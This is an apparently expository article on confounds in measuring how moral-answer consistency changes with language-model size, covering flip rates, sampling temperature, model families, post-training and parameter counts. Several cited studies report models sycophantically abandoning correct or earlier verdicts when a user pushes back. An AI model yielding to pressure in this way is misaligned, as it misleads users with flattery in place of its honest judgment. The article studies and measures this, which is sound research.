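# Confounds in measuring how moral answer consistency changes with model scale

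## Moral consistency, model size and the flip rate

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Researchers study how such models answer moral questions. One property they measure is moral consistency, which here means framing invariance, or giving the same verdict on a case when only its presentation changes. Many studies compare this property across models of different sizes, and several report that larger models are more consistent. This doesn't establish that size itself is the cause, and the usual measure, the flip rate, can mislead on that question in several ways.

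### One dilemma in two wordings

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models a case in which a repairman cannot afford surgery that might spare his daughter a permanent disability, and has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads the same facts with either the proposal "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and must agree or disagree. A model that agrees with the first proposal should disagree with the second. If it agrees with both, its verdict on the robbery has changed with the wording, which counts as a flip. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a flip occurs.

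A model flips when its verdict on an action changes, whether or not the word it answers with changes. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) uses pairs such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" A consistent model gives the same answer to both of these questions, but it has to give opposite answers to the robbery pair. Researchers therefore recode every answer as a verdict on the action before they count flips. From here on, "yes" means approval of the action, whatever word the model used.

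After this recoding, the commercial models from US companies approved of the robbery in 40% of responses to the "should" wording and 98% of responses to the "should not" wording. Four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters went from 52% to 100%. Chinese commercial models changed less, from 25% to 41%.

The recoding can count a coherent view as a flip, because someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently reject both proposals. Elkins and Chun had human annotators read 198 responses and found only one that took this view, so it explains few of the flips. The annotators also found that, of 102 responses the agree/disagree coding counted as approval, 39 did not really approve, mostly because the model's written reasoning opposed the action. The percentages above are therefore best read as upper limits on approval. Plain paraphrases avoid the logical problem,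 but a study that uses them still has to check that they preserve the meaning.

### Size, training and sampling

Model size usually means parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covers models with 0.27 billion to 1000 billion parameters. Its counts for the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates because the developers do not publish them. Published counts can also be ambiguous. The version of Google's Gemma 4 labelled "4B" in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) has 4.5 billion effective parameters and 8 billion in total.

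A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their data, design and training method, such as the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token, then post-train it to be an assistant that follows instructions. Takemoto preferred post-trained models because base models often reply unreliably to conversational prompts. But post-training can alter consistency. Moore and colleagues found that the base version of the large Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent across related questions on a topic than the post-trained version.

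A model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" when asked a yes/no question. The software that runs the model then draws an answer from these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, higher values flatten them, and lower values sharpen them. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the 0.7 becomes about 0.84. As temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 produces the same answer as one that gives it 0.99. Elkins and Chun drew 30 answers per condition at a temperature of 0.7, Takemoto kept the default settings, and other studies use greedy decoding.

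### The claim under examination

To support a scaling claim, a researcher measures consistency in several models, relates it to parameter count, and interprets the slope as an effect of scale. On this interpretation, making a model bigger will make its moral verdicts depend less on wording.

Data for such comparisons has existed since at least 2024. *SaGE* (2024) assembled 50,000 moral questions covering 10,000 scenarios, with paraphrases written by a language model, and collected answers from 11 models. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested two sizes of Llama 3 on five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages, at temperature zero. The 70-billion-parameter model was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter one, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Across their 16 models, Elkins and Chun report a negative correlation between parameter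 count and sensitivity to framing, with size accounting for about a quarter of the variation (p = 0.05). They call the relationship inconsistent, and their least sensitive model was a mid-tier one.

Other results do not fit the claim well. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured moral flips in 23 vision-language models from seven families. In five of those families, the largest model was not the most consistent. Their manipulations included misleading context and repeated user denial, which are harsher than neutral rewording, so the results are only indirect evidence about paraphrasing.

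The largest models may differ little in consistency. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models kept their verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 paraphrase pairs. With ten pairs, the uncertainty is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the counts cannot rank these models. If the largest models do differ little, a slope fitted across a wide range of sizes will depend heavily on how the small models behave.

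### Consistency, correctness and agreement with people

A model can be consistently wrong. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, notes that on ordinary factual tasks, a model that gives the same incorrect response to every version of a question has low sensitivity and no accuracy. Consistency is even weaker evidence of accuracy on moral questions, because they often have no agreed answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) argue in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that one cannot dismiss sensitivity to wording as variation around a true value when nobody has defined that value.

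De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues separated the two properties experimentally. They trained the small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged better. On ambiguous scenarios, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% after. Over the same training, accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

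The same researchers also asked the small model and a 31-billion-parameter one to choose the better of two arguments, showing each pair in both orders. The small model did not choose the same argument both times in 33.5% of pairs, and the large one in 10.7%, nearly always because the choice flipped with the order. On the pairs where each model was consistent, the small one matched human preferences 78.5% of the time and the large one 80.4%. Most of the improvement with size was therefore in consistency, although the agreement figures slightly understate the larger model's advantage, because it was consistent on many more pairs, probably including some harder ones.

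Not every change of answer is a failure, but a single flip rate counts corrections and mistakes alike. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged models' answers to arithmetic problems. One model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working.

A third property is agreement with people, which the trolley study scored separately as the distance between a model's preferences and those of human respondents. Llama 3 8B and 70B were both among the three closest of 19 models, although they differed in consistency. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest away, largely because its preferences were close to all-or-nothing where people were divided. Takemoto reports that larger models are closer to human preferences, which is evidence about agreement but doesn't show whether those models give the same verdicts when questions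 are reworded. The claim that preferences become more coherent with size concerns another property, which is how answers to different questions fit together.

### The expected flip rate

Take one case in two wordings. Let *p* be the probability that the model says yes under wording A, and *q* the probability that it says yes under wording B. Suppose the model answers each in a separate session, so that neither answer can influence the other. The verdicts differ in two ways: yes to A and no to B, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or no to A and yes to B, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). These cannot both happen, so the chance of a flip is their sum:

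*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If the wording has no effect, *q* equals *p* and the expression becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* is 0 or 1. A model unaffected by wording will therefore still flip on 50% of cases at *p* = 0.5, 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99.

Under greedy decoding, the model instead outputs yes whenever the probability of yes exceeds one half. Whether the answer flips therefore depends only on whether *p* and *q* lie on opposite sides of one half, not on how far apart they are.

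| Yes under wording A | Yes under wording B | Flip rate, independent samples | Flip under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 18% | no |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% | no |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 45.5% | no |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 50% | yes |

The lower two rows show how badly the methods can disagree. Greedy decoding misses a large framing effect when a change of wording lowers the probability of yes from 0.95 to 0.55, yet it records a complete reversal for a tiny shift from 0.52 to 0.48. For that last row, sampling gives a flip rate of 50% with or without the shift. Moore and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by comparing the answer probabilities directly, which detects changes that leave the favoured answer the same, but many commercial services do not provide those probabilities.

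The expected flip rate for a set of cases is the average of the rates for the individual cases, so a few undecided cases can produce most of the flips. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with probability 0.99 in half its cases and 0.5 in the other half, and wording has no effect. Its flip rate is 26%, and the undecided half contributes 25 of those 26 points. Real data have a similar pattern. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, then edited the text in ways meant to leave the conflict intact or to add a small persuasive cue. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

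The formula only works for separate sessions. If the second question comes in the same conversation, the model can see its earlier answer. Huang and Zhang found that models in this situation changed a moral verdict far less often than independent redraws would predict. A flip rate from a continuing conversation therefore measures something different from a flip rate across separate sessions, and the two don't belong on the same line of a plot.

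### Four causes of a falling flip rate

Suppose a small model answers yes with probability 0.7 under both wordings of every case, and a large model does so with probability 0.95. Wording affects neither model, yet the expected flip rate falls from 42% for the small model to 9.5% for the large one. A graph of these rates would look like evidence that scale reduces framing effects.

Here the cause is sharper outputs, meaning that the large model concentrates its probability on one option. Sharpness can also hide a real framing effect, because a probability already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore warns that a near-zero difference between wordings may reflect either robustness or saturation.

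Answers near chance produce a similar slope. A small model that cannot follow the question and answers at random flips on half the cases. A larger model that understands the task will flip less, but the improvement may have nothing to do with moral judgment. A model that gives the same one-word answer to every question also distorts the measure, because its flip rate is 0% on plain paraphrases and 100% on "should" and "should not" pairs.

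When the small models in a sample come from different developers than the large ones, data, design and post-training vary along with size. Elkins and Chun note another confound in their own sample. The smallest models ran on local machines in quantised form, with their weights stored at reduced precision, so they differed from the larger models in how they were run as well as in size.

Sampling settings are the remaining cause. The small model in the example flips on 42% of cases at a temperature of 1, on 26% at 0.5, and on none under greedy decoding. If researchers run small models at one setting and large ones through a commercial service at another, part of the slope comes from the settings. The direction of the error is hard to predict. When Elkins and Chun lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero for seven models, measured sensitivity to framing increased.

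## Choosing models that differ in size and in little else

A study of scale needs models that differ, as far as possible, only in parameter count. Most published comparisons instead use whatever models are available.

### How a family difference becomes a size trend

Suppose a researcher tests four models. The two from family A have 1 and 4 billion parameters, and both flip on 30% of cases. The two from family B have 16 and 64 billion, and both flip on 10%. Within each family, the flip rate is the same at both sizes. But a straight line fitted to all four flip rates against the logarithm of size falls by 4 percentage points per doubling, and size appears to account for 80% of the variation.

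Pooling families can also reverse a trend. If family A's small and large models flip on 20% and 10% of cases, and family B's on 30% and 20%, the flip rate falls by 5 points per doubling in size within each family, but the line fitted to all four models rises by 1 point per doubling.

Size could still matter despite the flat slopes in the first example. Flip rates might drop suddenly somewhere between 4 and 16 billion parameters in every family, but comparing these four models could not reveal such a drop because the two families have no sizes in common. Testing a 16-billion-parameter model from family A would help distinguish the effect of family from that of size. A flip rate near 30% would suggest that family explains the difference, while a rate near 10% would suggest that size does. Without overlapping sizes, even a regression that adjusts for family cannot separate the two effects.

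### What else changes between models

Developers train their models on different texts and for different lengths of time. Training time matters even when size is fixed. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined 37 early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's internal arrangement of moral concepts took shape within the first 2,000 to 5,000 training steps, but the accuracy of the study's probes kept rising after that.

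Post-training can make two models of the same size behave very differently. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of a conversation, had the user reply with either a neutral remark or an opposing opinion, and measured how often the model then abandoned the verdict. In one case, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes 3, an assistant that Nous Research built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, abandoned its verdict on this case with probability 0.12 after the neutral remark and 0.94 after the opposing opinion. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same base model, the probabilities were 0.49 and 0.60.

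Release date matters because developers revise their data and tuning between versions. Reasoning mode also matters, since many recent models can either write out their reasoning before answering or answer at once. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) asked models what a person in a difficult situation should do and, in a separate call, what they would do as that person. Two of the models sometimes chose an action they had judged wrong, and reasoning about the stakes before choosing moved their choices back towards their judgments. If the large models in a sample reason before answering and the small ones don't, part of any trend with size may come from that difference.

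The way a model runs can also vary with size, as with the compressed small models in Elkins and Chun's sample. Many large models run only on a company's servers, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that OpenAI's models may change even within one version. Downloaded weights stay fixed, so another researcher can repeat the measurement on the same model.

### Moral robustness in six model families

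*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that family can matter more than size. The researchers tested 15 models from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama families. Each model played 100 personas and answered the 30 scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey that uses ratings from 0 to 5. Some items ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding right and wrong, and others ask how much the respondent agrees with a moral statement. Each persona answered every item ten times at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

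They computed two quantities from the ratings. For persona *p* and question *q*, let *μ*<sub>*pq*</sub> be the mean of the repeated ratings and *σ*<sub>*pq*</sub> their standard deviation.

- Moral robustness is 1 divided by the average of *σ*<sub>*pq*</sub> over all personas and questions. It is high when a model repeats itself closely.
- Moral susceptibility measures how much the persona matters. For each question, take the standard deviation of *μ*<sub>*pq*</sub> across the 100 personas, then average over the 30 questions.

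Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measure is the reciprocal of the average standard deviation, which makes small differences in stability look large. The average standard deviation was about 0.31 rating points for the three least robust models and 0.009 for Sonnet. When one answer in ten differs from the rest by a single point, the standard deviation is 0.32. The least robust models therefore behaved roughly as if this happened for nearly every pair of persona and question, and Sonnet as if it happened for about 3% of them.

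Model family accounted for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness. Six random groups of the same sizes would account for 36% on average across the 15 models, so the high figure is partly due to having many small groups, but chance almost never produces 96%. Costa and colleagues report no systematic effect of size on robustness, and their scores for individual models are consistent with that. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than the smaller Flash Lite (10.0 against 27.7), and GPT-4o scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o Mini (9.8 against 12.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (108 against 92), but the margins of error overlap.

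Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04, and family accounted for 54% of its variance, which is not clearly more than chance (p = 0.14). Within a series, susceptibility rose by 0.056 ± 0.035 per step up in size (p = 0.15). Larger models may respond slightly more to the persona, but the evidence is weak.

Robustness and susceptibility both differ from framing invariance. Robustness measures how stable a model's answers are when the same wording is repeated. A model could give a question the same rating ten times and then give a paraphrase of it a different rating ten times. Susceptibility measures how answers change when the prompt assigns a new persona, but a new persona is supposed to change the answer.

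### Is post-training the cause?

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training is the main determinant of robustness, because robustness differs sharply between families and seems not to depend on size. But models in a family also share pretraining data and architecture, and usually run on the same company's servers, so a comparison between families cannot isolate the effect of post-training. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that moral judgments cluster by provider. Its author says only that the pattern is consistent with an effect of post-training.

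In a later experiment that tests part of the inference, Costa and Vicente (2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*) gave four released models further training on computer code and repeated the questionnaire. Robustness fell by 60% on average after training on secure code and by 75% after training on code with security flaws. Size and pretraining did not change, so later training can have a large effect on robustness. But a 75% fall is a factor of four, while the most and least robust models in the earlier study differ by a factor of 33. The experiment doesn't show what causes the rest of that gap.

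Pretraining can also affect how firmly a model holds a verdict. Huang and Cai measured 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In most of them, the tendency to abandon a verdict under pressure was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it by a median of 0.11. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of abandoning a verdict after an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when instruction-style data entered the later part of pretraining.

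The results were different for which cases a model gave way on. For six assistants, the model's behaviour without pressure explained part of this pattern. The checkpoint just after preference training (a post-training stage that teaches a model to favour some responses over others) predicted 85% to 98% of the rest, compared with at most 15% for the base model and at most 44% for an assistant built from the same base by another method. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division inside the models, where pretraining produces the representations of moral concepts and post-training alters them in ways that differ by model family.

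The inference is therefore plausible but unproven. A direct test would measure robustness in the base and post-trained versions of each model family. If the base models already differed as much as the post-trained ones do, post-training could not be the main cause. But developers have not released base versions of most of the models that Costa and colleagues tested, including the Claude models at the top of the ranking.

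### Suites trained on the same data

The best-controlled comparison uses a suite, which is a set of models that one group trains at several sizes on the same data. Comparing models within a commercial series gives less control, and comparing models from unrelated families gives the least.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe the standard suite in *Pythia*. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same texts in the same order. The group released 154 checkpoints of each. It trained every size twice, once on the full dataset and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed.

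Even within the Pythia suite, the ratio of training data to parameters changes with size. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so the large models are much less thoroughly trained for their size. Researchers can use the checkpoints to compare models at equal tokens per parameter, for example the finished 12-billion-parameter model with the 1.4-billion-parameter one after 35 billion tokens. But then the total amount of data differs, and the smaller model is still partway through its training schedule. No design can hold both total data and tokens per parameter fixed as model size varies, so researchers have to state whether they are studying the effect of extra parameters alone or of parameters and data growing together.

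Pythia has other limits for moral questions. Its models are base models, which often handle conversational questions badly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out the two smallest sizes, both below 410 million parameters, because they performed poorly. Pythia also has only one training run per size, so it is unclear how much of a difference between sizes is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs per size from different random starting points, but only up to 410 million parameters.

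OLMo-2 is a newer alternative, with sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters and public checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. Huang and Cai used it to measure moral verdicts across sizes. They modelled the verdict a model gives after the user's reply as a weighted combination of the opinion the user stated, the verdict the researchers had planted, and the verdict the model gives when it sees the case alone. In the finished assistants, the weight on the model's own verdict rose from −0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 32 billion. In the base models, it did not grow with size.

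This suggests that larger assistants rely more on their own judgment under pressure, and that the trend depends on post-training. The result doesn't measure the effect of rewording, and Huang and Cai caution that data, training objectives and training length change together with size in the models they studied. The 1-billion-parameter assistant's answers also depended strongly on the order of the options, so the trend is less certain at the low end.

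### Siblings within a series

Most researchers want to know about finished assistants, which commercial series offer in several sizes. Models in the same series share a developer and usually a release date, so comparing them avoids much of the confounding in a pooled sample. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* offers one such comparison. It scored how much each model's moral preferences varied when the same dilemmas appeared in 107 languages, with higher scores meaning more variation.

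| Series | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 19.8 | 13B: 21.0 | 70B: 18.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 14.9 | – | 70B: 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 19.9 | – | 70B: 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 22.9 | 9B: 24.7 | 27B: 21.7 |
| Qwen 2 | 7B: 22.2 | – | 72B: 21.1 |

In four of the five series, the largest model varied less than the smallest, by an average of 1.4 points. Size may have a small benefit, but moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters raised the score by 5 points, more than any gap between models in the same series. A study that used Llama 3 for one size and Llama 3.1 for the other could find a substantial trend in either direction. Translation is also a harsher change than paraphrase, and its quality varies by language.

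Comparing sibling models does not isolate the effect of size either, because developers may tune them differently. Huang and Cai's results for Llama 3.1 show how much tuning can matter. Meta, Nous Research (Hermes 3) and the Allen Institute for AI (Tülu 3) each built assistants from the same two base models. The table gives the increase in the probability that an assistant abandons a planted verdict when the user states an opposing opinion instead of making a neutral remark. The test items were factual claims.

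| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Hermes 3 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Meta's assistant | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Models with the same pretraining and the same two sizes can differ in how yielding to pressure changes with size. In a plain transcript format, yielding rises with size in the base models, hardly changes in Tülu 3, and falls in Meta's assistant and Hermes 3. In each assistant's own chat format, yielding falls with size in all three, by 0.26 for Meta's assistant but only 0.05 for Hermes 3.

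In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) found a similar dependence in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They pressed models to abandon correct factual answers. Post-training could make small models less robust, but it usually made large ones more robust. Pressure shifted preferences slightly more as base models grew, and less as post-trained models grew. Neither study tested moral rewording, but both give good reason not to put base models and assistants on one trend line.

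The same training recipe can work differently at different sizes. In the OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the pattern of cases on which a model gives way was mostly in place after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). In the 32-billion-parameter model, it formed mainly during reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful outputs.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs to make it more capable, is a further complication. The small model may copy the larger one's verdicts, which would hide an effect of size. It may also copy them only for familiar wordings and remain unstable on unusual ones, which would exaggerate the effect. Distilled models can also have misleading family names. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models on the outputs of its much larger R1, but Huang and Cai's list of models shows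 that the 70-billion-parameter version started from Meta's Llama 3.3. Comparing that version with R1 as small and large members of one family would therefore mix the effect of size with differences between the two companies' pretraining.

The best available test of how size affects consistency in assistants would apply one documented post-training recipe to several sizes of one model suite, with no distillation from the larger models. Where that is impractical, the next best choice is to compare sizes within each of several model series that cover overlapping sizes. If consistency changes in the same direction in most of them, one developer's tuning decisions are unlikely to explain the trend.

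### Pooled families

Pooled samples are popular because they cover a wide range of sizes. Takemoto, for example, reports a trend towards human preferences across 75 model configurations. The rank correlation between size and distance from those preferences is −0.73, and the fitted curve implies that the distance shrinks by about 7% each time model size doubles. A large sample makes it less likely that one unusual model drives the result, but it doesn't remove confounding if large models generally come from different developers than small ones or receive more post-training. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports the opposite trend on its own small set of questions, with larger and more capable models further from its human baseline.

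Some pooled studies find that models of similar size differ a great deal. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same social situations in eight versions. One version was neutral, and others added a cue such as confidence, distress or a request for reassurance. They scored each model's sensitivity as the share of version pairs in which it sided with the user in one version but not the other. The 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest average score, which is consistent with larger models being less sensitive. But scores varied widely among the seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, even though the largest of these was only twice the size of the smallest.

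That sample included only one model smaller than 7 billion parameters and only one larger than 14 billion, both Llamas. Any trend across the full range therefore depends heavily on those two models. Huang and colleagues call their size analysis exploratory and warn against a causal reading. The spread among similar-sized models still indicates how large a difference family and training alone can produce.

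A pooled trend can also go in the opposite direction, with larger models less consistent. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored how consistently models used the same level of moral reasoning across six dilemmas, and found a rank correlation of −0.46 between size and consistency, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had one of the lower scores, while Ministral 8B was almost perfectly consistent. All the models scored above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, so the ranking depends on small differences. The measure also compares different dilemmas, which may call for different reasoning.

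### Deciding what counts as size

Takemoto's study relies on outside estimates of undisclosed parameter counts, and an error in an estimate moves that model along the horizontal axis and changes the slope. Costa and colleagues avoided estimates by ranking the models in each series by size, numbering them from 0 for the smallest. This preserves the order but treats every step as equal, whether the larger model has twice the parameters or ten times as many. In one of their seven series, the models, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, are different versions of the same size.

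Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, and it is not obvious which should matter for moral consistency. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert and limits how much the model can store. The active count includes only the weights used for a given token and largely determines how much computation goes into that token.

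Ranking models by total parameters can give a different order than ranking them by active parameters. The models Costa and Vicente used include Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose names give the total and then the active count in billions. The second has more total parameters but fewer active ones. Its total count is about 23 times its active count, a larger ratio than that between the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llamas. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, which Costa and colleagues rank as small and large, have 109 and 400 billion total parameters but the same 17 billion active ones.

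Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, avoid this ambiguity, but how their parameters are counted can still matter for the smallest models. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding weights, which convert tokens into the numbers a model works with and back again. Without them, the smallest Pythia model has 19 million parameters instead of 70 million, and the ratio between the largest and the smallest rises from about 170 to about 600. If a sample includes mixture-of-experts models, a researcher can plot the results against total and active parameters separately. A trend that appears on only one plot depends on how size is defined.

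## Checking that small models answer the question at all

A well-matched set of models is of little use if the smallest ones cannot do the task. A model that doesn't understand a moral question still produces answers, and researchers can still compute a flip rate from them. Low accuracy would expose this problem on a factual test, but moral dilemmas usually have no official answer, so chance-level answering needs another definition. A model answers at chance level when the probability of each answer stays the same whichever dilemma it is given. Both picking at random and always saying yes fit this definition.

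### What chance-level answers score

A model that picks yes or no at random, with equal probability, flips on half of all cases. With five equally likely options, a random model flips on 80% of cases, because its second answer matches its first only one time in five. A model that randomly says yes 95% of the time, whatever the case, flips on only 9.5% of paraphrases. One that always says yes never flips on paraphrases but flips on every "should" and "should not" pair.

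Some studies compare the probabilities of the answers under each wording instead of counting flips. A model that picks yes or no with equal probability gets a perfect score on such a measure, because its probabilities are the same under every wording. The table gives expected scores for three models that ignore the case. The last two columns use a measure called question-form consistency, explained below, on which 1 means identical probabilities and 0 means certain but opposite verdicts.

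| Model | Flip rate, paraphrases | Flip rate, "should" and "should not" | Consistency, paraphrases | Consistency, "should" and "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Yes 95% of the time | 9.5% | 90.5% | 1 | 0.29 |
| Always yes | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

If small models favour one word when they answer, they will look steady in a paraphrase study, which may hide a real improvement with size. The same models will look extremely unstable in a study of "should" and "should not" pairs, which may create a false trend with size.

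Real models favour particular words and positions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moved the correct option around in multiple-choice knowledge questions and found that the score of the small Qwen3-1.7B changed a great deal, while larger models were less affected. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that most models, unlike the human participants, tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so their verdicts depended on how the question was worded. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in an earlier generation of models, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Replacing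 neutral A/B labels with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Large models can have this problem too. In the study of yes/no bias, Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On an index where a model that always says no would score −1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning off. Yet when Huang asked the same model to rate how acceptable each action was on a numerical scale, its ratings were coherent and close to the average of the models tested. Sonnet could evidently tell the dilemmas apart, and the problem was the yes/no format. Turning reasoning on moved the index 0.70 towards zero. Near-constant answering is therefore a reason to retest a model in another format before concluding that it cannot understand the question.

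### Reading consistency and uncertainty together

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models short moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. They used three question formats, in which a model had to choose A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or answer yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action to the other. They used each format with the actions in both orders, which made six wordings per scenario. They sampled repeated answers at a temperature of 1 to estimate the probabilities *p<sub>z</sub>* that a model assigns to the two actions under each wording *z*, and computed two scores from these probabilities.

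Question-form consistency, or QF-C, measures how similar these probabilities are across the *n* wordings. If *p̄* is the average of the *p<sub>z</sub>*, then

QF-C = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ KL(*p<sub>z</sub>* ‖ *p̄*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical. The second score, question-form entropy or QF-E, measures how undecided the model is under a typical wording:

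QF-E = (1/*n*) Σ H(*p<sub>z</sub>*)

H is entropy. For two actions, it ranges from 0 bits, when the model is certain, to 1 bit, when it is split 50/50. An 80/20 split gives about 0.72 bits.

The two scores are linked because the entropy of the average, H(*p̄*), equals QF-E + (1 − QF-C). A model's overall uncertainty is thus its average indecision across wordings plus its inconsistency between them. With two actions, H(*p̄*) cannot exceed 1 bit, so QF-C can never be lower than QF-E. A model with a QF-E of 0.9 therefore scores at least 0.9 for consistency, even if its answers are unrelated to the question.

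A model that answers at random has a consistency (QF-C) and an entropy (QF-E) of 1, and Scherrer and colleagues mark this point on their plot. Estimates from small samples would be somewhat lower, but with five answers per wording, as in their clearer scenarios, a random model's consistency would still average about 0.86, which looks good. High consistency is therefore informative only when entropy is low. Low consistency with low entropy indicates firm answers that depend on the wording. A model that always picks the first action listed would score 0 on both, because swapping the order reverses its choice.

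The survey tested models from 2023 or earlier, so its results are dated, but they show how similar failures can produce opposite consistency scores. Six models, the smallest in their families, were unusually uncertain overall in scenarios where one action was clearly better. Three were from OpenAI, two from the research group BigScience and one from Google. The OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the question format and the order of the actions, so they scored as inconsistent. The other three were unsure under every wording, so they scored as consistent. Size alone did not determine which models failed. OpenAI's text-curie-001, with an estimated 6.7 billion parameters, was among the six, while Google's Flan-T5 with 250 million was not.

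### Clear cases as a competence check

The scenarios with a clearly better action have a right answer to check against, which dilemmas lack. In one, a driver approaching a pedestrian crossing the street can either slow down and wait or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. GPT-4 generated 1,142 such scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent ones, and three human annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable. The final set has 687 scenarios, and all three agreed on about 90% of the judgments.

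A model that ignores the scenario picks the better action half the time if the researcher balances the order of the options and the word that counts as correct. This is true whether the model answers at random or always gives the same answer, so accuracy on clear cases detects both. With all 687 scenarios, a random model would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. With 50 scenarios, the range would be roughly 36% to 64%, which is too wide to identify a weak model reliably.

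Accuracy on clear cases also gives a rough estimate of how many flips come from guessing. Suppose a model guesses at random on a fraction *g* of cases and otherwise answers correctly and consistently. Its accuracy on clear cases is 1 − *g*/2 and its flip rate is *g*/2. A small model that scores 80% on clear cases would therefore flip on 20% of cases through guessing alone. If it flips on 22% of dilemmas, most of those flips could come from failing to follow the question. This estimate assumes that the model guesses equally often on dilemmas and clear cases, but it probably guesses more often on dilemmas because they are harder to follow.

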